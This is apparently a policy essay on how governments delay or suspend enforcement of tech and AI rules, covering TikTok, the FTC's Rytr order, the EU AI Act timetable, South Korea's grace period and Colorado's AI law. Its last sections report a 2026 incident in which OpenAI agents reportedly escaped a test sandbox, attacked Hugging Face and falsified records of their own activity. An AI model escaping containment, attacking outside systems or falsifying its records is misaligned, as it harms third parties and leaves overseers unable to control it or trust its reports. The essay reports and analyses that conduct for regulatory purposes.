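The pause ended with a sale that TikTok completed on January 22, 2026, one day before the last postponement ran out, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Schulze's *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026) reported that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15% of the new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. ByteDance's share is just below the 20% that counts as foreign control under the Act. In December, Axios' *TikTok signs deal for U.S. unit after yearslong saga* (2025) put the value of the American business at around $14 billion.

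Congress got the sale of TikTok a year late, and no company paid a fine. The unenforced law probably helped bring about the sale, because each pause in enforcement was temporary and ByteDance could not count on another. This is some evidence that a rule can have an effect without a penalty, though the effect here depended on the possibility of enforcement. Americans also spent that year using an app that Congress considered a security risk.

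### The FTC changes its mind about Rytr

Rytr sold a writing service that could generate customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people, and that some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. To settle the case, Rytr agreed not to offer any service for writing reviews. The commission approved the settlement order that December, with two members dissenting. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman the next month.

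A year later the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action* describes this as the FTC's first step under the White House's AI Action Plan. The plan, released in July 2025, told the commission to review its past orders and change those that unduly burdened AI innovation. Both remaining commissioners voted to cancel the order, and the FTC promised to keep pursuing people who used AI to break the law or lied about what their AI could do.

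The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rests mainly on the legal argument that the original complaint did not support holding Rytr liable for giving others the means to deceive. A company can be liable on that ground if it supplies misleading marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or should know that its customer will use the product illegally. The complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself or knew that anyone had published a false review. The service also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit. The commission also found the separate unfairness charge weak because the complaint offered no good evidence of substantial harm.

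The Rytr case differs from TikTok's because the FTC gave reasons for thinking that Rytr had never broken the law. Ferguson had made much the same argument in his dissent, ten months before the AI Action Plan. An agency should be able to correct its predecessors if it concludes that they misread a statute. But nobody argued the other side, because Rytr agreed to the cancellation. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* counted more reopened FTC orders in 2025 than in any earlier year, so companies and consumers have less reason to treat the commission's settlements as permanent.

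Fake reviews are still illegal. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) notes that the FTC also wrote to companies about its 2024 rule against fake reviews, and concludes that the agency is now more interested in those who publish them than in those who sell the software used to write them. That may be fairer to toolmakers, but it gives the FTC more work, because if 500 customers post fake reviews, it has to find 500 violators instead of one.

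### Less federal interest in biased algorithms

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can break federal law without intending to discriminate, if a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. This matters a great deal for hiring software, because few vendors tell a program to reject women and an investigator is unlikely to find written proof of intent. A statistical comparison like the impact ratios in New York's audits may be the only sign of discrimination.

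In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability under all statutes and regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles federal complaints of discrimination at work, then told its staff to close by the end of September any pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

The president described the order as setting priorities, but it fails at least one of the tests for ranking. He objected to the doctrine itself, which he considered a threat to equal treatment, so more staff would not have changed the order. An official could still pursue an employer that discriminated on purpose. But if software advances 30% of men and 15% of women and nobody intended the difference, the federal agency is now unlikely to ask the employer to justify it.

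Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal it. A rejected applicant can still sue after filing a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and getting a notice of the right to sue. But an applicant rarely knows how the software treated other applicants. The commission can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit, so when it stops pursuing these cases, enforcement is left to applicants, who are much less likely to discover a violation.

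The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises many lenders, also retreated. In April 2025 its leadership told staff to halve the number of examinations and leave more enforcement to the states. In May it withdrew 67 guidance documents, including guidance on how lenders that use complex algorithms should explain why they turned someone down. In November it proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on equal credit.

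Even with the guidance withdrawn, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and borrowers can sue for up to five years after a violation. A lender whose software produces only a score still has to work out what lowered it. But federal examiners are now less likely to ask about this, and small lenders looking for instructions have fewer official documents to consult.

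### Federal action against state AI laws

The administration has also tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Attorney General Bondi announced the task force to her staff in a January 9 Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

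The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of onerous state laws by March 11, but it had not done so when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* appeared that spring. Even without the list, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law on April 24. Elon Musk's company xAI had filed the suit on April 9. The law would have required the developers and users of certain AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination starting June 30, 2026. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

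The government argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, accused the state of forcing companies to build "woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology" into their products, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. The state's supporters would answer that a company can correct a biased tool without favouring anyone.

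No court decided the case. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* describes the new version as relying on existing federal and state civil rights laws to judge whether a system is biased. Colorado politicians were already trying to amend the law, so the lawsuit doesn't fully explain the change. But a federal lawsuit makes a law more expensive to defend, and states have to pay for lawyers whether they win or lose.

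On July 1 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) explains that the commission would treat it as unfair or deceptive for a company to steer its system's answers towards undisclosed aims, including ideological ones. The FTC also proposed that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. A company that adjusted its model to satisfy a state could then face a federal case for doing so. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. As of late November, the statement was still a proposal.

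In August the Justice Department supported xAI against Minnesota, which has banned "nudification" technology that turns ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in other people's lawsuits. The case doesn't involve hiring or disparate impact, so the administration evidently objects to state laws for reasons beyond its dislike of that doctrine.

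Only Congress can settle most of this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover largely the same subjects. In November Trahan called for a version that would leave more protective state laws in force, and Broadband Breakfast expects the debate to move in January to a House with a Democratic majority. As of November 29, 2026, the federal government had issued orders, recommendations and proposals against state AI laws but had not enacted a statute overriding them.

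States have meanwhile continued to act. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14 under ordinary laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices.

The federal retreat is also selective, and AI companies can still face federal enforcement. In June 2026 the administration used export controls against Anthropic, and in November the Justice Department set up a second task force, this time to coordinate its own criminal and civil cases involving AI. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the task force would also be the department's link to the White House's "Super Intelligence Force".

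### Whether non-enforcement makes conduct legal

Whether non-enforcement amounts to legalisation depends on what companies expect to happen if they break the rule. A violation that nobody prosecutes today can still be expensive if a later government, a state or a private plaintiff can bring a case. The four federal retreats leave companies with very different amounts of liability.

| Conduct | Federal change | Still forbidden? | Who could still act |
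|---|---|---|---|
| Distributing TikTok before its sale | A year's suspension and written assurances | Yes, unless Bondi's reading of the Act is correct | A later Attorney General, for five years, if the waiver fails |
| Selling a tool that can write reviews | Cancelled order | Usually not, in the FTC's current view | A later FTC majority, or states under their own consumer laws |
| Using hiring software with an unjustified disparate impact | Low priority for federal agencies | Yes | Rejected applicants, and states or cities with similar laws |
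| Refusing credit without specific reasons | Fewer examinations and less guidance | Yes | Borrowers, for five years, and state authorities |

The phrase fits TikTok best, at least from February 2025, when the app stores openly resumed distributing it even though the statute prohibited them from doing so. Even there, "legalisation" is slightly too strong, because companies that believed their conduct was legal would not have needed the government to give up its claims irrevocably.

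Rytr is in a better position than a company whose violation the government has agreed to overlook, because the FTC found no violation. A future commission could disagree, but it would have to bring a new case and answer the published objections to the old one.

In *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*, Dowd points out that an agency's decision not to act does not stop other people with standing from suing. Applicants could still sue an employer that stopped checking its hiring algorithms in 2025 because of the executive order.

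But time limits reduce that exposure. A worker generally has 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a federal discrimination complaint. Someone rejected by a biased program in May 2025 would have run out of time by early 2026 and could not wait for a more sympathetic government in 2029. Many applicants will never learn that software rejected them, so for some employers non-enforcement may be close to legalisation after all.

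The size of the penalty matters too. A small chance of a revived case was worth worrying about when the fine could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If the maximum were $1 million, as under SB 53, a 5% chance of a later prosecution would add at most $50,000 to the expected penalty. The managers who decided to take the risk might also have left the company by then.

### Discretion and the rule of law

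Defenders of enforcement discretion point out that legislators write prohibitions more broadly than anyone wants officials to enforce them. Without discretion, an agency would have to treat a harmless mistake like a deliberate fraud. If courts could order agencies to act, the groups with the most money for lawyers would choose the government's cases. Agencies also need to be able to admit mistakes. Ferguson objected that the theory behind the Rytr case could also condemn anyone who makes pencils or word processors, which somebody might use to write a false advertisement.

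Defenders can add that voters elected a president in 2024 who had promised to save TikTok, and could judge the results at later elections. A sudden shutdown would have taken the app away from well over 100 million Americans, perhaps just before a negotiated sale made that unnecessary. The sale did eventually happen. In *Texas*, the justices also pointed out that Congress has its own tools, including oversight hearings, budgets and the confirmation of officials.

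The rule-of-law objection is that the president's job is to carry out statutes, including those he dislikes. Congress had already weighed the harm of a shutdown against the security risk, and the Supreme Court had rejected the constitutional challenge. If the president can suspend the law for a year by writing letters, Congress has no obvious way to insist on it. Congress could pass the same law again, but he could suspend that too. Cutting the Justice Department's budget would be unlikely to make it enforce more. In the Bill of Rights of 1689, the English Parliament declared it illegal for the Crown to suspend laws without Parliament's consent.

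In *Heckler*, the Court relied mainly on arguments from scarce resources and expertise. These arguments are strong for ordinary priorities but weak in the TikTok case, because the Justice Department did not need an investigation to find out that Apple was distributing the app. Foreign policy is a more serious justification, because the administration was negotiating the sale with China, but Congress had allowed for negotiations by providing the 90-day extension. The Rytr decision is much easier to defend, since the commission publicly explained why it thought the law did not apply.

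The order on disparate impact is a harder case. A president may reasonably give priority to intentional discrimination, and agencies cannot investigate every statistical difference. But the order directed agencies to downgrade a whole class of violations that Congress had defined, however serious the individual case. A court would probably not call this abdication, because the agencies still enforce the rest of the statutes. After *Texas*, most challengers would also struggle to get a court to decide the question.

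Temporary non-enforcement also gives a government influence over the companies it spares. Each time a TikTok pause was about to expire, Apple, Google and the others needed another one or had to cut off a service that millions of their customers used. An AI developer in the same position might hesitate to criticise the administration or refuse it access to a model, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that the pause was the reason.

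## Postponed duties, grace periods and rules without enforcement powers

The TikTok statute gave President Trump no authority to suspend it for a year. Lawmakers and ministries can lawfully create a similar period without enforcement by delaying the sanctions for a new duty, and several of the best-known AI laws have had such a period.

Suppose a law requires companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. The legislature might postpone the start date by a year, which makes an unlabelled chatbot legal until then. It might instead keep the start date while the regulator promises that it will not normally fine anyone for the first year. The unlabelled chatbot is then illegal, but the company can expect to avoid a fine unless it does serious harm. Or the duty might start a year before the regulator's powers do, so that the regulator can't demand documents or impose fines during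 that year.

If a legislature postpones a duty for a year, suspends penalties for that year or leaves the regulator without enforcement powers, the expected penalty for that year is roughly zero. But postponing the duty removes more pressure to comply than suspending penalties does, because a private contract may require compliance with the law. For example, a bank's contract may require its software supplier to obey all laws in force. Once a duty to label chatbots has started, a supplier of unlabelled chatbots breaks that contract even though no regulator will fine it. It would not be in breach if the legislature had postponed the duty.

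### The AI Act's timetable

The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 changed some of those dates.

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on the most harmful AI practices | None |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on makers of new general-purpose models | None |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers over those makers; duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes | None |
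| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent | New bans |
| December 2, 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | Four extra months |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 | None |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Moved from August 2, 2026 |
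| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Moved from August 2, 2027 |

The AI Act's bans took effect first, in February 2025, but nobody could fine a company under the Act for breaking them until the Act's general penalty rules applied that August. Even then, a fine required a national authority, and many countries were late in naming theirs. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says enforcement of the bans began on August 2, 2026, 18 months after companies had to obey them.

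By design, the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect a year before the powers to enforce them. From August 2025, the maker of a new model had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Makers of the most advanced models also had to deal with risks of large-scale harm. But until August 2026, as Christoph explains, the AI Office could engage with these companies only informally. It could not compel them to hand over documents, evaluate a model without the maker's consent, or order a company to withdraw one.

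### What a developer risked in the year between

Suppose a developer released a model in September 2025 without publishing the training summary. If it published the summary on August 1, 2026, it would have broken the law for about eleven months but would almost certainly not be fined. Fining a breach that ended before the Commission had the power to fine would conflict with the principle that a penalty must be in force when someone commits the offence. If the summary was still missing on August 2, the breach would continue under the new powers, and the maximum fine would rise from nothing to at least 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer that cared only about fines could therefore wait until just before August 2, 2026 to publish, a year after the legal deadline.

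Skipping work that a developer couldn't do later, such as assessing a model's dangers before release, was riskier than delaying work it could, such as writing a summary. If the model is still on the market, the AI Office can now ask for the records, and a gap in them may be hard to explain. The developer also risked a bad start with a regulator it would deal with for years. A copyright holder or customer might have sued in a national court, though it is uncertain how far the Act's duties would support such a claim.

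Several large developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice during that year, even though they did not yet face fines. The AI Office spent the time working on the code and on guidelines, and it sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of getting its powers. A duty without enforcement powers ought to work roughly this way, with companies learning what the regulator expects before it can punish them. But outsiders have no official findings about how many developers complied in the first year, because the office could not make them answer.

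The Act also gave developers more time to comply for older models. A developer that released a model in July 2025 has until August 2027, while a competitor that released a similar one a month later had to comply at once.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed, and why

The largest postponement covers what the Act calls high-risk systems. The uses listed in its Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's summary. Duties for these uses were postponed by 16 months, and those for high-risk AI built into products that already need safety approval by 12 months. For machinery, the Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

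The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official text, attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for certifying systems. Standards matter because the Act's wording is general, requiring, for instance, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it meets the requirement the standard covers. Without one, a vendor of hiring software has to guess what level is appropriate, and any of the 27 national authorities might disagree.

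The lack of technical standards better explains which duties the EU postponed than the unreadiness of national authorities does. Those authorities also share responsibility for enforcing the bans and the new transparency duties, but the EU did not postpone these, except for a four-month delay for marking content from older systems. It also gave the authorities two more bans to enforce. If unreadiness alone had been enough for a delay, the EU should have postponed these rules too. But they depend much less on technical standards, since a company can label a chatbot without one.

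The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support tools. The final law sets fixed dates instead. Industry experts help write the standards, and companies would have had less reason to hurry if their own duties could not start until the work was done. Fixed dates remove that incentive to delay, but if the standards are late again, the duties will take effect without them.

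The Commission estimated that its whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs. It did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. That argument is hard to accept for the postponement. A job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool in early 2027 will have less protection than under the old timetable, and the Commission could at least have tried to estimate such losses for different lengths of delay.

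The delay can also become a permanent exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. A single unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. The original Act had a similar exemption, but its cut-off for Annex III systems was August 2026. Now a vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged for years. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. The exemption will help vendors less if they update their software often, though it gives them a reason to avoid major improvements.

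Companies learned the final dates late. According to the law firm Garrigues, the Council adopted the Omnibus on June 29, and it entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. By then, a company that took the old deadline seriously would have finished most of its preparations.

### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Among other things, it requires companies to tell users about AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year for both fines and investigations (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). The ministry said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, which Digital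 Today lists as deaths, human rights violations and national damage.

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, called the Act largely an empty shell while the ministry was still drafting the detailed rules. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, he quotes official documents that describe the intended effect of the grace period as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". He also points out that the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and expects most of the actual regulation to come from South Korea's privacy law.

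The grace period reduces deterrence less than it seems to, because the fine is so small. If the ministry caught one violator in five and always imposed the maximum, the expected penalty would be $4,000, which few large companies would notice. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, but the law firm Cooley (2026) lists disobeying such an order among the violations that lead to a fine, so the penalty for disobeying is also small.

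The pause in investigations may matter more. A regulator that spent the first year inspecting companies and sending them private warnings would know how common violations were before it began to fine anyone. South Korea's ministry has instead learned mainly from companies that came to it with questions, and companies that ignored the law had no reason to do so. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (Cho, 2026) reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries by late September, including 212 about the transparency duties and 117 about how to tell whether a system is high-impact.

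The queries support the ministry's case for waiting, since they suggest that many companies could not tell what the law required. Some were unsure whether the law applied to them at all. The lawyer Kang Ji-won warned in November that a bank that builds its own software to screen loan applicants might argue that it provides loans rather than AI and therefore has no duties. Kim (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that under this reading the bank might not have to tell applicants that software assessed them. Business groups worry instead that the law covers too much. A federation of large companies asked for 19 changes to it in October, and the newspaper Busan Ilbo reported complaints that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI sold to customers. If the ministry had fined a bank in February, it would have punished the bank for choosing one of two plausible readings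 of the law.

The ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. It aims to publish them in January 2027 and has promised them by the end of June at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The minimum grace period ends on January 22. If the guidelines are not ready until June, the ministry will have to either fine companies under criteria it is about to replace or extend the grace period.

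The law may also change. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend it between June 22 and August 3 alone. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (Ahn, 2026) describes some bills that would add duties, such as limits on what AI agents may do, and another that would exempt simple photo editing from labelling. As of early December 2026, the Act is in force and the grace period is still running.

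### How Colorado's law disappeared before it started

Colorado's AI Act shows what can happen to a law before it takes effect. The state passed the act, which xAI later challenged, in May 2024. It rested on a duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The original start date was February 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, but the legislature later moved it to June 30. A first attempt to rewrite the law failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

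Senators introduced the replacement bill on May 1, 2026, and gave it final approval on May 12 by 34 votes to one, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Polis signed it two days later, while xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 law was pending, and that law never applied to anyone.

The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, and that only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Companies must still tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, such as one about a job, loan or flat. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role, and that person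 can ask for a human review.

Even after January, companies will have some protection from penalties. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and a chance to fix the violation if a fix is possible. A company that has sent no notices to rejected applicants could wait for the attorney general's letter before sending any. For violations of this kind, Colorado has in effect added three years without penalties to the earlier postponements. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the start date again.

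The new law is weaker but may be easier to enforce, because a rejected applicant can see whether an explanation arrived within 30 days but can't see whether a company took reasonable care. Someone who favours delay could say that two years of argument produced a more practical law, but applicants have lost the protection of a general duty to prevent discrimination, and an explanation will not show them how the software treated everyone else.

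### Who gains from a delay

Supporters of delay argue mainly that early enforcement is unfair. If the standards don't exist and the authority hasn't decided what the law means, the first companies it fines will be unlucky rather than unusually bad. As Stigler pointed out, punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence. An authority that starts before it is ready may lose its first cases and look weak for years. Some regulated companies like the delay. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (Shim, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business presented South Korea's law as a reference for regulation elsewhere, and stresses the country's choice of guidance over punishment in the first year.

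Critics reply that a delay rewards the companies that did the least to prepare. Tech Jack Solutions' *Colorado Replaced Its AI Law*, a consultant's briefing, told companies that had built a compliance programme for the 2024 law that it was now "over-engineered". The consultant presumably hoped to sell them a revision, but these companies had spent money on requirements that Colorado then dropped, and competitors that had done nothing avoided all of that expense.

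Critics also argue that companies learn from each delay to expect another. Some invented figures suggest when this should worry a legislature. Suppose that preparing steadily for a new law costs a company €1 million, and preparing in a rush at the last moment costs €1.6 million. If the only uncertainty is whether the date will move, a company that waits pays €1.6 million if the date holds and €1 million if it moves, so the most it can save is a little interest and some running costs. But if the legislature may repeal the duty, waiting can save the full €1 million. The company should then wait if it thinks the chance of repeal is above 37.5%.

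On these figures, Colorado's change discourages early preparation more than the EU's postponement does. The EU delayed its high-risk duties but kept most of their content, so a company that prepared early will probably still need what it built. A company that prepared for Colorado's impact assessments no longer needs them there. A legislature that has to postpone a duty can limit the harm by keeping its content, unless the content is the reason for the delay.

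### Telling preparation from retreat

Governments nearly always describe a delay as time to prepare, so the description is poor evidence that they are preparing. Better evidence would be things that cost money or are hard to reverse: published standards, inspectors already at work, organisations approved to certify systems, and guidance that arrives early enough for companies to use it. Another good sign would be that the authority can now do something it could not do when the delay began.

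By these measures, the EU has made some progress, though much of it concerns rules that it did not postpone. The AI Office has filled the post of lead scientific adviser, a scientific panel of 60 experts has met for the first time, and complaint channels are open, but all three mainly support the Commission's own supervision. For the postponed high-risk duties, the law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk appeared at about the same time as the Omnibus. The guidelines should help companies that don't know whether the rules cover them. But news reports in August still gave the same low count of national contact points as in March, and a later deadline by itself does little to prepare a country that has no working authority.

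The Omnibus sets dates for some of the missing guidance. By September 2, 2027, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, which leaves companies three months before the Annex III duties begin. For the standards, the preamble states only that the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time". It also states that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent expert staff, subject to the EU's budget process. So far, the office's largest recruitment drive since the Omnibus has offered temporary contracts.

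South Korea's support desk and guidelines help companies prepare. The ministry shows less sign of having prepared to enforce the rules, because it has postponed the investigations that would teach its staff how to find violations. The year's grace period will look worthwhile if it ends in January and the ministry opens a few ordinary cases within months. If the ministry extends it because the guidelines are late, companies will have good reason to doubt the next end date too.

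Colorado has retreated from its original AI duties but is still regulating under a replacement law. The attorney general has opened a rulemaking under that law and must finish the rules on explanations to rejected applicants by January 1, when companies must start following them.

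## Cases in which authorities acted, and the laws they used

Colorado's attorney general cannot enforce the state's new AI law before January, but older laws already let governments act against AI developers. Between June and December 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, California sued OpenAI, and the European Commission, the only one of the three to rely on a statute written for AI, questioned both companies.

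Much of this goes back to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### Why SB 53 required no report

SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The definition is narrower than the name suggests, so a company that has lost control of its own models may not have had one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the four kinds of incident the definition covers.

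| Kind of incident | What else the definition requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or changes or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | The risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident | Far less damage |
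| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

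The officials were clearly right about injury and damage. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had reached five customer datasets. That is far less than $1 billion of damage.

It is less clear whether the law covered the agents' deception. The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, though KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding that kind of evaluation. Mission Local reported that an outside review by the research non-profit METR found the agents had also falsified some records of their own activity. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply because nobody had designed the test to produce that behaviour. The state would still have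 had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, so Snow's reading is probably the better one. But a developer in OpenAI's position applies the definition to itself before any official sees the facts.

Legislators added some of these conditions to the bill late, in response to its opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI might have had to report its loss of control even though nobody was hurt.

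Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener was running for Congress when he defended the old bill, so he had a reason to present the veto as a mistake. But he is right about the audits, since outside researchers examined the attack only because OpenAI allowed them to.

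SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI mentioned the danger of models escaping a test, or whether anyone at the office asked about it.

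Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She also said that none of the frontier companies had reached the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. A lack of reports to the Office of Emergency Services could therefore mean either that nothing reportable has happened or that developers have failed to report incidents. Researchers encountered the same problem, null compliance, in New York. A year earlier, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to check compliance.

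### From a blog post to a lawsuit

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. A less watchful victim might never have noticed the attack. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to an incident in May at a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed, according to Mission Local.

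OpenAI then gave METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, access to study what had happened, but limited them to an 18-day period. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the attack. A prosecutor could use their report to understand the models' behaviour, but not to determine whether OpenAI's managers had been careless.

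California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30. His office also said it was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

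On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it kept them in secure, closely monitored environments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes they are true but has not yet proved them.

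OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state counts only 27 incidents that OpenAI disclosed publicly. If both figures cover the same kind of event, OpenAI publicly disclosed about a third of them.

Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A company that receives a subpoena can interpret it narrowly, and the state then has to ask a judge for more. That may be one reason to sue, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before trial.

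#### Two old laws

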